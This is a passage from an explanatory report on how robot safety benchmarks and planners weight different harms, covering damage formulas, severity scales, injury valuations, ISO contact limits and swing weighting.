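| Wineglass | 1.0 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 |
| Plate | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 |
| Box of crackers | 0.1 | 0.8 | 200 | 1 |
| Robot | 0.01 | 1.0 | 70 | 0.2 |

Suppose each of them receives a knock of 55 newtons, entirely along its direction of acceleration, for one step. The wineglass has a load of 55, which is 40 over its tolerance, so the formula gives 4,000 points of damage and its health drops to 0. The plate is 5 over its tolerance and loses 50 points. The crackers, which have a load of only 5.5, and the robot lose nothing.

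This distinguishes between objects far better than a single ceiling of 200 newtons, but the results depend on the values in the table. A one-step knock of 15 newtons leaves the wineglass unharmed and one of 16 destroys it, so its health scale is almost a yes-or-no indicator. The robot's $\alpha$ is so small that a knock has to exceed 7,000 newtons to register. A bottle of beer has the same four values as the wineglass, though most people would expect the bottle to survive harder knocks.

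Balaji and colleagues present the model as an approximation and let users edit the values. They aim for a reasonable proxy for unsafe interactions, not a perfect model of every material. They list the manual work of setting the values as a limitation and suggest that language models could do much of it.

Heat damage likewise reduces health for each degree outside a tolerated range, and liquid damage depends on the number of simulated droplets touching the object. These formulas also contain exchange rates. A laptop loses all 100 health points if it exceeds its limits by one newton of load for one step, by 20 droplets for one step, or by 10 degrees for 100 steps.

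Here the exchange rates have a clear meaning, because dropping a laptop and pouring water on it can have the same outcome, a ruined laptop. An engineer could in principle test the rates by damaging laptops in both ways. The VSI has no comparable test for how many newtons equal a degree of tilt, because those two violations need not share an outcome.

The difficulty returns when an evaluator compares different objects. Fan and colleagues describe OopsieVerse as making severity comparable across objects, and a health of 40 does always mark the same point between undamaged and completely damaged. But a wineglass and a laptop at 0 have lost the same amount of health, although the laptop's owner has lost much more money. An average of health over objects would treat the two losses as equal. The score also covers only objects and the robot, so it doesn't measure injuries to people.

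### Policies scored by damage

Balaji and colleagues used the damage score to test GR00T without further training on the tasks. It opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts, but did so without damage in only 4%. Across four kitchen tasks, it succeeded in 73% of attempts, including 18% without damage. Another VLA, π0, succeeded in 17.5% of attempts at the same tasks, none of them without damage.

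The paper reports 30 attempts per task, but every percentage in its GR00T results is a multiple of 4, which would fit 25 attempts, not 30. With 25 attempts, the 4% would be a single rollout. The low rates of safe completion are clear either way, but small differences between tasks mean little.

One task shows why an evaluator should score failures as well. GR00T succeeded in 20% of its attempts to move an object from a counter into a microwave, and none of those successes caused damage. The average health of the scene was still only 29 out of 100, so all the damage came from failed attempts.

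The damage score also worked as a training signal. In one set of experiments, people demonstrated tasks by remote control, some with live health bars on the screen. A policy trained on all the demonstrations of wiping a countertop completed the task every time, but only 35% of its attempts were safe. Across five tasks, policies trained on demonstrations made with the health bars, or on data with the damaging parts removed, completed more attempts safely.

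In another set of experiments, Balaji and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the total damage from the reward. Safe completion rose from 13% to 33% for putting a cereal box on a shelf, from 20% to 100% for moving a cup of water, and from almost 0% to over 80% for placing a plate on a counter. Without this penalty, the plate policy had learned to drop the plate because that was the quickest way to get it near the target.

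They then tried two of the tasks on a real arm, with 20 trials for each training method. Filtering out damaging demonstrations cut unsafe behaviour from 75% of trials to 15%, while task completion stayed about the same (70% and 75%). Because a real robot has no health reading, they judged these trials by visible damage, spills and unsafe contact.

This is good evidence that less computed damage goes with safer behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the numbers are calibrated. Nobody compared the computed damage with what happens to real wineglasses and laptops, and a policy could improve in all these tests even if the conversion between heat and force were wrong by a factor of ten. Most of the reported results also turn health back into a yes-or-no outcome. In the training experiments, an attempt counted as safe if every object's health stayed above 95, and in the GR00T tests it had to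 cause no damage.

### Worst depth, summed depth and duration

Once the depths are on a common scale, an evaluator still has to decide how to combine the control steps of a rollout. Let $d_t$ be the normalised depth at step $t$. The VSI takes the worst depth, $\max_t d_t$. OopsieVerse adds up damage over time, $\sum_t d_t$. A third option is to ignore depth and record how long the violation lasted, which is the number of steps with $d_t > 0$.

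The choice matters because different hazards last for very different times. Fan and colleagues reconstructed the timing of every violation in 22,500 rollouts, recorded at 20 control steps a second. They took the longest unbroken violation in each affected rollout and found the median for each kind:

- Contact above the force limit lasted one step in the tabletop tasks and four in the kitchen tasks, or at most 0.2 seconds.
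- An object pushed out of place stayed there for 42 and 47 steps, or a little over two seconds.
- A carried object that tilted too far stayed tilted for 24 and 57 steps.

Consider two constructed violations with these typical lengths, scored with the SafeVLA-Bench anchors.

| Constructed violation | Worst depth | Summed depth | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 500 N impact lasting one step | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 step |
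| A plate 6 mm out of place for 42 steps | 0.2 | 8.4 | 42 steps |

The impact is five times as bad as the nudge by worst depth, but the nudge is more than eight times as bad by summed depth and 42 times as bad by duration. An evaluator who adds up depths over time will therefore get a score that mostly measures displaced and tilted objects, even if the anchors are sensible.

Duration also doesn't measure how badly an object was displaced. Fan and colleagues measure movement from where the object started, so a plate stays in violation until something pushes it back, even if the arm has moved away. In a 100-step rollout, a nudge at step 10 adds about 90 violating steps and the same nudge at step 90 adds about 10, even though the earlier nudge does no more harm.

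Duration matters when each step adds harm. A cup that stays tilted may keep spilling, and a laptop on a hot stove keeps getting hotter. It therefore makes sense for OopsieVerse to accumulate damage, but its published equation doesn't include the length of a step. If an engineer halved the simulator's time step, a steady squeeze would do twice the damage in the same time unless they also halved $\Lambda$.

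Worst depth suits brief impacts, but it can depend on a single reading. Fan and colleagues caution that their simulator calculates contact only once per step, which smooths out short peaks, so the recorded force is partly an artefact. When they counted only force violations that lasted at least two consecutive steps, 64% of those in the tabletop tasks and 30% of those in the kitchen tasks disappeared. The average VSI fell from 0.139 to 0.105 in the tabletop tasks and from 0.251 to 0.196 in the kitchen tasks. Some of the discarded violations may have been noise, but a real blow can also end within a twentieth of a second.

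The median also hides some long contacts. In a tenth of the tabletop rollouts with a force violation, the force stayed above the limit for at least 16.7% of all steps, which is over a second and a half in a 200-step rollout. The VSI scores such a rollout the same as a one-step knock with the same peak force. It also gives ten separate 300-newton knocks the same score as one, 0.5.

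## Severity scales from safety engineering and injury research

The severe anchors and damage formulas above contain numbers that benchmark designers chose by hand. An evaluator who wants an outside basis for weights can use severity scales from safety engineers and injury researchers, who have graded harm for decades. How useful their grades are depends on the type of scale.

An ordering ranks harms from mild to grave but doesn't specify how far apart they are. A threshold marks a single point, such as the force at which contact starts to hurt. A ratio scale has a true zero and meaningful ratios, so a loss of $200 is twice a loss of $100.

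Only a ratio scale supports addition. Converting losses from dollars to euros, for example, multiplies each one by the same factor, so the totals stay in the same order. An ordering can use any numbers that preserve the order. If an assessor ranks a joint overshoot lowest, a zone entry next and a collision highest, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 express that ranking, and so do 1, 10 and 100. The table applies both sets of numbers to the violating steps of the three constructed policies.

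| Policy (constructed) | Total with 1, 2, 3 | Total with 1, 10, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 686 | 1,200 |
| B | 672 | 3,460 |
| C | 200 | 2,620 |

A has the worst total in the first column and the best in the second, although the assessor's opinion of the three hazards is the same in both.

### Severity categories in a military standard

*MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's 2012 standard on system safety, sorts accidents into four severity categories. An accident belongs in a category if it meets any one of that category's conditions. The table leaves out the conditions for environmental damage.

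| Category | Harm to people | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| 2, Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| 3, Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4, Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Less than $100,000 |

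This scale ranks severity, with category 1 as the worst. The dollar limits give some information about the size of losses, but not enough to add them up. Two marginal losses could total $200,000 or almost $2 million, and category 1 has no upper limit, so it covers one death as well as a hundred.

The categories suit weapons and aircraft better than kitchen robots. A chipped mug, a ruined laptop and a worn gearbox all count as negligible, and so does a bruise that doesn't cause anyone to miss a day of work. An evaluator who applied the standard to A, B and C would probably put nearly every violation in the bottom category.

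The dollar limits also depend on the edition. The 2012 edition raised them, so some losses fall into a milder category than they did before.

### Objections to arithmetic on ranks

Engineers often do arithmetic on ordered categories anyway. The best-known case is failure mode and effects analysis, a method for listing the ways a product can fail. Engineers rate each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect in time, then multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number.

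A failure rated 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection scores 54, as does one rated 3, 6 and 3. The ratings are ranks, so the tie is probably not justified. A severity of 9 is unlikely to be three times as bad as a 3, and an occurrence rating of 6 is unlikely to mean three times as many failures as a 2. A 9 for severity may mean a danger to life and a 3 an irritating rattle, while the step from 2 to 6 for occurrence may mean a thousandfold increase in failures.

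The same problem affects risk matrices, which combine a severity category and a probability category into one label. In the MIL-STD-882E matrix, a frequent negligible accident and an improbable catastrophic one both get the label "medium".

The risk analyst Tony Cox set out the standard critique of these matrices in 2008. One of his examples, which *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells, compares two fuel leaks under an earlier edition of the military standard. The first leak spills 1 ounce five times an hour, and the second spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency category. The first leak is rated a medium risk because a 1-ounce spill counts as negligible, and the second is rated high because a 10-pound spill counts as marginal or critical. But the first leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, more than five times as much as the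 second.

Cox also proved that some errors of this kind are unavoidable. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that when one hazard rates medium and another rates high or low, there is always some chance that the matrix has them in the wrong order. Cox estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

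The errors are worst when frequent hazards are mild and rare ones are severe. For example, a matrix might have two categories for frequency and two for severity, each measured from 0 to 1 and split at 0.5. Suppose the frequency and severity of every hazard add up to 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is rated low, and its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 is rated medium, but its risk is only 0.09. Under this assumption, every medium hazard carries less risk than every low one, so a manager would set priorities better by choosing at random. Robot hazards may well follow a similar pattern. Policy A, for example, has 600 joint-limit steps and two collision steps.

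People who use these methods argue, among other things, that a matrix is only used to decide which hazards get attention first and how senior a manager must sign off on them, so occasional errors between neighbouring categories are tolerable. The car industry took this view of failure analysis in 2019, when its American and German trade bodies replaced the risk priority number with a lookup table that gives severity the most influence and assigns each failure a high, medium or low priority for action. This is a good argument for sorting hazards into categories, but it does not justify adding up their scores.

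Another reply is to make each category a fixed multiple of the one below. If each severity category is ten times as bad as the one below, and each frequency category ten times as frequent, adding a hazard's two ranks gives the order of magnitude of its risk. An analyst can use this sum to rank single hazards but can't add the sums of different hazards, because two hazards with a sum of 5 have a combined risk of about 5.3 on the same scale, not 10.

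The third reply is that data are often scarce, and assigning a rough category is more honest than inventing a probability. That is fair for a new aircraft with no accident record. It is less convincing for a robot policy with 100 recorded rollouts, because the evaluator already has the counts and would lose information by converting them to "frequent" and "remote".

### Injuries as fractions of a statistical life

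The Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which crash researchers use, ranks injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (unsurvivable), but the numbers show only their order of severity. US transport agencies turn it into a ratio scale by assigning each level a fraction of the value of a statistical life, the amount they use to value preventing one death.

The value of a statistical life comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, and is not the price of a particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), last updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million as the current figure for analyses with a base year of 2025.

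The FAA, the US aviation regulator, tells its analysts to multiply the current value by a fixed fraction for each level of injury. The last two columns below follow from those fractions.

| AIS level | Fraction of a statistical life | Value at $14.2 million | Equivalent number of minor injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Minor | 0.003 | $42,600 | 1 |
| 2, Moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 | 16 |
| 3, Serious | 0.105 | $1,491,000 | 35 |
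| 4, Severe | 0.266 | $3,777,200 | 89 |
| 5, Critical | 0.593 | $8,420,600 | 198 |
| 6, Unsurvivable | 1.000 | $14,200,000 | 333 |

The department's fraction increases about 16-fold from minor to moderate injuries but only about doubles from moderate to serious. Suppose one robot causes six minor injuries and another causes one moderate injury. An evaluator who adds AIS levels would rate the first robot three times as bad (6 against 2), while one who adds the department's fractions would rate the second 2.6 times as bad.

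The fractions come from research on quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines how long people live with how healthy they are. The US Department of Transportation (2011) explains that researchers rated each type of injury in transport accidents by severity and duration, then grouped the ratings by AIS level. Each fraction therefore summarizes many road and transport injuries. If robots mostly pinch fingers, the table's fraction for minor injuries may be too high for them.

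This is the only severity scale in this section whose values can be added. It also measures injuries in dollars, the same unit as a gearbox repair. But the exchange rate between injuries and repairs is much less certain than the exchange rates among injuries. In its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), the US Department of Transportation set a central value of $9.1 million for a statistical life and told analysts to repeat their calculations with $5.2 million and $12.9 million. Going from the low value to the high one makes every injury about 2.5 times as expensive relative to a gearbox repair, while a moderate injury still counts as much as 16 minor ones.

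Choosing the value is partly a policy decision. In 2023, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed using twice the adult value for children. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the economist W. Kip Viscusi objected that there was "no sound rationale" for the Commission's approach. Anyone who scores a household robot also has to decide whether to use a different value for children, even if they choose one value for everybody.

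### Contact limits by body region

ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), gives limits on how hard a robot may press on or strike different parts of a worker's body. It distinguishes contact in which the robot can clamp a body part from contact in which the person can recoil. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the limits largely to a University of Mainz study that measured pain thresholds at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. They report that the limits for contact lasting less than half a second are at least twice those for sustained contact.

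*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the force limits for sustained contact. The 200-newton ceiling in *SafeVLA-Bench* exceeds all of them except those for the back and shoulders (210 newtons) and the thighs and knees (220 newtons). The limit for the face is 65 newtons.

These limits separate acceptable contact from unacceptable contact, but they don't determine how much worse 300 newtons is than 150. Ratios between limits are also unreliable as weights, because they depend on which physical quantity the evaluator compares. One such ratio would make a blow to the face about twice as bad as a blow to the hand, because the face has about half the limit.

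Zanella and colleagues show how to convert a force limit into other quantities by treating the body part as a spring. If $F$ is the force limit and $k$ the stiffness of the body part, the energy stored at the limit is $F^2/2k$. The highest safe speed of the robot before impact is

$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R},$$

where $m_H$ and $m_R$ are the effective masses of the body part and the robot, meaning the mass that each brings to the collision. The table applies these formulas to the force limits and body data that Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi list, for a robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms. It uses the limits for sustained contact throughout.

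| Body region | Force limit | Energy at the limit | Highest robot speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 0.03 J | 0.14 m/s |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 0.13 J | 0.68 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 0.61 J | 0.39 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 0.39 J | 0.31 m/s |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 0.48 J | 0.33 m/s |

The hand's limit is 2.2 times the face's in newtons, 4.6 times in joules and 5 times in metres per second. The choice of unit can even change which body part has the higher limit. The hand tolerates more force than the abdomen, but the abdomen is much softer and can absorb more than four times as much energy. All three columns describe the same limits, so none is a better source for the weights than the others.

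The threshold is also uncertain. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports new measurements in which pain began below the specification's limits and reached the most people could bear above them. Researchers in this field usually take the third quartile of the measured values as representative, which is the force or pressure at which about three-quarters of the sample have already started to feel pain.

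Pain is also much milder than most of the harms in the AIS table. In the same study, very few of the people who reached the most pain they could bear had even minor bruising. A robot can therefore exceed a contact limit without causing an injury that would have a value under the Department of Transportation's fractions.

The limits now have a firmer place in the standards, although they are still formally guidance rather than requirements. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 (British Standards Institution, *Robotics*, 2025) includes most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the limits kept their values and moved to Annex M, which is informative (non-binding). A binding clause refers to the annex, and another requires integrators, the companies that install robots, to measure contact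 forces and pressures.

An evaluator should note which edition a limit comes from. ISO warned in 2016 that it expected the values to change, and DIN's *Collaborative Safety* lists a successor project on biomechanical thresholds that began in June 2025.

The standard also applies only to industrial workplaces where the people present are working adults. It excludes household products and service robots that the public can approach. An evaluator who applies its limits to a kitchen robot is extending data on healthy adults to children and frail people, who may be hurt more easily.

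### Putting a risk beside a loss

None of these scales covers entry into an empty keep-out zone, which only raises the chance of harm. An evaluator can compare a zone entry with actual damage by using its expected harm as the weight:

$$w_i = \sum_o P(o \mid i)\, L_o$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of one event of kind $i$, such as a zone entry. $P(o \mid i)$ is the probability that the event leads to outcome $o$, and $L_o$ is the loss from that outcome. When only one harmful outcome is possible, the weight is the probability of harm multiplied by the loss.

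In a constructed example with losses in dollars, a joint overshoot always causes $2 of wear, and a collision with a fixture always causes $150 of damage. A zone entry has a 1 in 500 chance of causing an injury valued at $20,000, so its weight is 40. At a second site, people are in the zone ten times as often, and everything else is the same.

| Event (constructed) | Weight at the quiet site | Weight at the busy site |
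|---|---|---|
| Joint overshoot | 2 | 2 |
| Zone entry | 40 | 400 |
| Fixture collision | 150 | 150 |
| Ratio | 1 : 20 : 75 | 1 : 200 : 75 |

A collision with a fixture counts almost four times as much as a zone entry at the quiet site, but less than half as much at the busy site. The order reverses when people are present 3.75 times as often as at the quiet site, which could happen if the owner moved a workbench or added a shift.

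The dollar value assigned to the injury matters just as much. The example uses $20,000, less than half of the $42,600 that the Department of Transportation's figures give for a minor injury. Using $42,600 changes the ratio at the quiet site to 1 : 43 : 75. Using the value for a moderate injury changes it to 1 : 667 : 75, and the zone entry then outranks the collision even though people are rarely there.

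Using only the typical injury is therefore a mistake. If nine out of ten injuries are minor and one is moderate, the average loss is $105,080, and the moderate injury accounts for 64% of it. The ratio at the quiet site would be 1 : 105 : 75, so the less common injury is enough to rank the zone entry highest.

The probability is usually the hardest part to estimate. Nobody can ethically let a robot swing at people to find out how often it hurts them, and waiting for accidents is slow. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of injury is below 1 in 500, an evaluator would need about 1,500 zone entries without an injury. It is more practical to split the probability into parts:

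$$P(\text{injury} \mid \text{entry}) = P(\text{person present}) \times P(\text{contact} \mid \text{present}) \times P(\text{injury} \mid \text{contact})$$

At the quiet site, a person might be present during 1 entry in 50, the robot might touch that person 1 time in 5, and half of those contacts might injure them. Multiplying these gives 1 injury in 500 entries. The owner can measure how often people are present with a door counter or a camera. Simulation can help estimate how often the robot touches them, provided the scenes contain people. The contact limits in ISO/TS 15066 are a rough guide to how often contact causes injury, since a contact well below them is unlikely to injure a healthy adult.

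The evaluator also has to avoid counting the same harm twice. If a zone entry ends with the arm hitting someone, and the score has a separate penalty for hitting people, the injury would count once in the expected harm of the zone entry and again in the penalty. One way to prevent this is to use expected harm only where the rollouts could not have recorded the harm itself, as in simulated scenes without people.

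The weights must also match the unit of counting. The example gives a weight for each entry, while the earlier table for A, B and C counts control steps inside the zone. B's 300 zone steps could be six entries of 50 steps each or 300 entries of one step each. If an average entry lasts 50 steps, a weight of 40 per entry becomes 0.8 per step, and using 40 per step would overstate the risk fiftyfold.

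When harm is measured by expected value, a 1 in 500 chance of losing $20,000 counts the same as a certain loss of $40. A company that owns hundreds of robots might accept that trade-off for damaged property. People may reasonably object when the loss is an injury, and someone who refuses to put a price on injuries will need to rank the hazards by priority instead.

For those who accept the calculation, the weights belong to a deployment rather than a robot, because they depend on who is nearby, how often they are there and what is within reach. This is awkward for benchmarks, since the same arm running the same policy could need weights of 1 : 20 : 75 on the night shift and 1 : 200 : 75 during the day. The standards also take the deployment into account. ISO/TS 15066 lists the frequency and duration of people's presence among the task characteristics that the integrator can document, and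 under the 2025 standard an integrator can validate only an application as collaborative, not a robot on its own.

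## Choosing weights and checking what they imply

Benchmark designers often lack the estimates needed for expected-harm weights, so they choose severity weights by hand. This can be reasonable if they publish the weights and check that people accept the comparisons the weights imply.

### A ranking with unpublished weights

In ForesightSafety-VLA, Lyu and colleagues rank policies mainly by a weighted sum over control steps and kinds of hazard, which they call channels. The main channels cover contact force, heat, distance from obstacles and boundaries, distance between two arms, and the order of actions. The cost of channel $k$ starts before the robot breaks the limit, when the signed margin $q_k$ falls below a positive warning threshold $\epsilon_k$:

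$$c_k(s_t) = g_k\big(\max(0,\ \epsilon_k - q_k(s_t))\big), \qquad CC = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, c_k(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $g_k$ is a shaping function that gives deeper incursions a larger cost, $w_k$ is the channel's severity weight, and $CC$ is the cumulative safety cost of the rollout.

The paper gives no values for the weights, the warning thresholds or the shaping functions. It mentions a "current release" of the benchmark but does not link to any code where a reader could look them up.

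The missing values can change which robot looks safer. In a hypothetical example, the warning threshold is 3 centimetres from a boundary. One robot spends ten steps 2 centimetres from the boundary, which is 1 centimetre past the threshold. Another stays well away except for one step 1 centimetre over the boundary, which is 4 centimetres past the threshold. The paper's description fits both a shaping function that returns the depth past the threshold in centimetres and one that squares it. With the first function, the costs are 10 and 4, so the robot that crossed the boundary looks safer. With the second, the costs are 10 and 16, so the robot that stayed inside the boundary looks safer.

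Lyu and colleagues tested policies in 66 simulated scenarios, with 50 rollouts for each combination of policy, task and setting. They report full results for four policies. OpenVLA-oft is a vision-language-action model, RDT and DP generate actions by diffusion (gradually refining random noise into a movement), and ACT imitates demonstrations.

| Policy | Safe successes | Unsafe successes | Safe failures | Unsafe failures | Average cost |
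|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% | 0.18 |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% | 0.29 |
| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% | 0.34 |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% | 0.39 |

The order of these four policies probably does not depend on the weights, because their shares of unsafe rollouts (21%, 36%, 42% and 49%) give the same order without using them. ACT's cost is also 2.1 to 2.4 times that of OpenVLA-oft in each of the five groups of scenarios. This supports the paper's conclusion that the more capable policies were also safer, at least for these four.

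Comparisons between hazards are less certain. For OpenVLA-oft, the average cost was 0.26 in the heat scenarios and 0.17 in the force scenarios, but the difference means little unless we know the weights. Rates of safe success are better evidence that the heat scenarios were the hardest, since Lyu and colleagues found that both OpenVLA-oft and ACT had their lowest rates there.

The paper's safety-adjusted success rate also raises a question about the warning margins. It discounts each safe success by $\exp(-CC/T)$, where $CC/T$ is the cost per step. For OpenVLA-oft, the discount lowers the rate from 42% to 35%, so the safe successes must have had an average cost of about 0.18 per step or more. If the costs in the table are also per step, as the paper suggests, this average is at least as high as the average for all rollouts, even though 21% of all rollouts broke a limit. Failures in which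 the robot hardly moved may have lowered the overall average, or the warning margins may be so wide that time near a hazard adds more cost than actual violations. Checking these explanations would require the thresholds and shaping functions.

The same uncertainty affects the paper's detailed example, a single rollout in which a robot lifts a pot. The arm spent about 40% of the rollout in the warning margin for heat without crossing the limit. It spent about 60% in or past the warning margin for the spatial boundary, which it crossed briefly. Lyu and colleagues use this case to show that a single count of violations misses long exposure. But whether the heat or the boundary contributed more to the cost depends on the unpublished values.

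Safety got worse when the researchers tightened the layout of the scenes or degraded the camera images. Rewording the instructions had little effect unless the new wording was ambiguous or adversarial.

### Weights inside motion planners

Papers on motion planning often publish their weights, but those weights have a different purpose, which is to help choose the robot's motion. This kind of planner simulates many candidate motions, gives each a cost and steers the robot towards the one with the lowest cost. *STORM* (Bhardwaj, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2021) uses a weighted sum whose terms include distance from the target pose, joint limits and collisions.

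They tested in simulation how the weights affect violations. In the joint-limit test, the arm moved to ten targets. In the self-collision test, it tried to reach five poses that it could not reach without hitting itself. The table shows how many time steps had a violation.

| Weight | Steps in joint-limit violation | Steps in self-collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,624 | 2,730 |
| 50 | 218 | 0 |
| 100 | 49 | not tested |
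| 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | not tested | 0 |

The smallest weight that eliminates a violation depends on the units of its cost term and on how strongly the target pulls the arm towards that violation. The smallest tested weights that worked were 500 for joint limits and 50 for self-collision, but nothing in the experiment supports treating a joint overshoot as ten times as bad as the arm hitting itself. Doubling the joint-limit weight from 500 to 1,000 did not change the violation count, so the sweep cannot show which weight better expresses how bad an overshoot is.

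*TACTIC* (Madan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives joint-limit and self-collision violations the same weight, 1,000. Its robot is meant to touch things with its whole arm, for example to roll a manikin onto its side, so the paper scores contact force separately. The equal weights can produce very different costs because the joint-limit term is a squared angle and the self-collision term comes from a learned classifier. A joint 0.1 radians into its safety margin has a term of 0.01 and adds 10 to the cost, while a self-collision for which the classifier returns 1 adds 1,000.

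When a candidate motion badly breaks either limit, the planner multiplies the penalty by another 1,000 instead of discarding the motion. The designers want the robot to avoid such motions almost entirely, and any very large number would work.

The planner's force term squares the force above the safe limit at each existing contact, then averages the results over all existing contacts. A single contact 10 newtons over the limit adds 100. If the arm also rests gently on something else, the average falls to 50, although the excessive contact has not changed. An evaluator who copied this formula into a safety score would therefore give robots a better score for making extra gentle contacts.

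Madan and colleagues report safety by counting the time steps with unsafe force, not by using the planner's cost. When a physical robot rolled the manikin over, it averaged 104 such steps, compared with 141 for expert human operators. However, the robot succeeded in only 12 of 20 trials, while the operators succeeded in all 20.

### Why a weight needs a range

Someone who judges finished policies needs weights that express how bad each hazard is, and might ask an expert how much more collisions matter than zone entries. An answer of "three times as much" could mean that one collision step is as bad as three zone steps, or that eliminating all the collisions under discussion would be worth three times as much as eliminating all the zone entries. These interpretations can lead to very different weights.

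Decision analysts have studied this problem for decades. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* sets out the theory of combining several goals in one score. Keeney later warned against the common mistake of judging how important goals are without specifying the range of outcomes.

Swing weighting avoids this mistake by asking an expert to compare specific changes, called swings. The evaluator first sets a best and a worst level for each hazard, for example 0 and 20 collision steps per 100 rollouts. The expert then imagines a policy at the worst level on every hazard and chooses the hazard they would most like to move to its best level. That swing gets a rating of 100, and the expert rates the others relative to it, so a swing that matters half as much gets 50.

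If $W_i$ is the rating for hazard $i$ and $R_i$ is the size of its range, the severity weight per step is

$$w_i = \frac{W_i}{R_i}.$$

The constructed policies B and C show why the range matters. B has 4 collision steps and 300 zone steps per 100 rollouts, while C has 20 and 60. The worst levels are therefore 20 collision steps and 300 zone steps. (Policy A has fewer of both than either B or C, so it comes first on these two hazards under any positive weights.)

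Suppose the expert says that the collision swing matters three times as much as the zone swing. The exchange rate between a collision step and a zone step is then

$$\frac{3/20}{1/300} = 45.$$

Suppose someone adds a fourth constructed policy, D, with 100 collision steps and no more zone steps than B. The collision range grows from 20 to 100. If the evaluator keeps the ratio of three, the exchange rate falls to $(3/100)/(1/300) = 9$.

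| Policy (constructed) | Collision steps | Zone steps | Total at 45 to 1 | Total at 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | 300 | 480 | 336 |
| C | 20 | 60 | 960 | 240 |

Before D is added, B's total is half of C's. Afterwards, C's total is lower than B's, although neither policy has changed and the expert has given no new judgments. D may be so bad that nobody would consider using it.

The error is keeping the ratio at three. An expert who thinks one collision step is as bad as 45 zone steps should now say that eliminating 100 collision steps matters 15 times as much as eliminating 300 zone steps, because $45 \times 100 / 300 = 15$. The exchange rate then stays at 45 and B stays ahead.

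The same thing happens when a program divides every hazard's count by the highest count among the policies tested and then applies fixed weights. Each new policy can change the exchange rates without anyone having to approve the change. The evaluator can prevent this by fixing the ranges before testing and keeping them even if a later policy falls outside them. The weights per step then apply to every policy, although the expert should confirm that the judgement still holds for counts outside the ranges.

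Like a plain count, swing weighting assumes that each step of a given hazard is equally bad. The evaluator can test this by splitting a range in half and asking the expert whether reducing collision steps from 20 to 10 is worth as much as reducing them from 10 to 0. If the expert values the second reduction more, a single weight per step is wrong.

Adding the costs also requires that the trade-off between two hazards does not depend on the level of a third. This condition can fail for robots. An expert may accept more joint overshoots to avoid a zone entry if the robot often hits things, because an entry is then more dangerous.

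### Putting exchange rates into words

The simplest way to check the weights is to write each exchange rate as a sentence about the robot. At twenty control steps a second, the 45-to-1 rate means that hitting something for a twentieth of a second is as bad as spending two and a quarter seconds in the keep-out zone. At 9 to 1, it is as bad as just under half a second there. A site manager can agree or disagree with either sentence without knowing the formula.

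Writing the sentence often shows that the hazards need better definitions. If the manager replies that it depends on what the robot hits and whether anyone is in the zone, one channel probably contains events of very different severity, and the evaluator may want to divide it before setting weights.

The sentences should cover every pair of hazards, because the weights imply exchange rates that nobody has considered directly. With three hazards, two of the rates determine the third. Suppose an expert says that one collision step is as bad as 45 zone steps and that one zone step is as bad as 6 joint-limit steps. One collision step must then be as bad as 270 joint-limit steps, or 13.5 seconds past a joint limit. If the expert says 50 joint-limit steps when asked directly, at least one of the three answers has to change. Ten hazards have 45 pairs, and nine of the rates can determine the other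 36, so the evaluator has many chances to catch such contradictions.

### Testing weights on pairs of rollouts

People often find it easier to say which of two outcomes is worse than to give a number. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, used such comparisons to check reward functions for self-driving cars. A reward function combines progress, collisions and other aspects of a drive in one number, so designing one raises the same problem as designing a safety score. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail, and in most cases they wrote to the researchers for missing information.

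Knox and colleagues first compared two imaginary drives, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. They assume that any reasonable group of people would prefer the parked car. They could calculate the total reward of both drives for nine publications, and seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score.

The other two passed this test, but Knox and colleagues also measured how much risk each reward function tolerates. They added a successful drive and looked for the probability of success $p$ at which the function is indifferent between parking and driving:

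$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1 - p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

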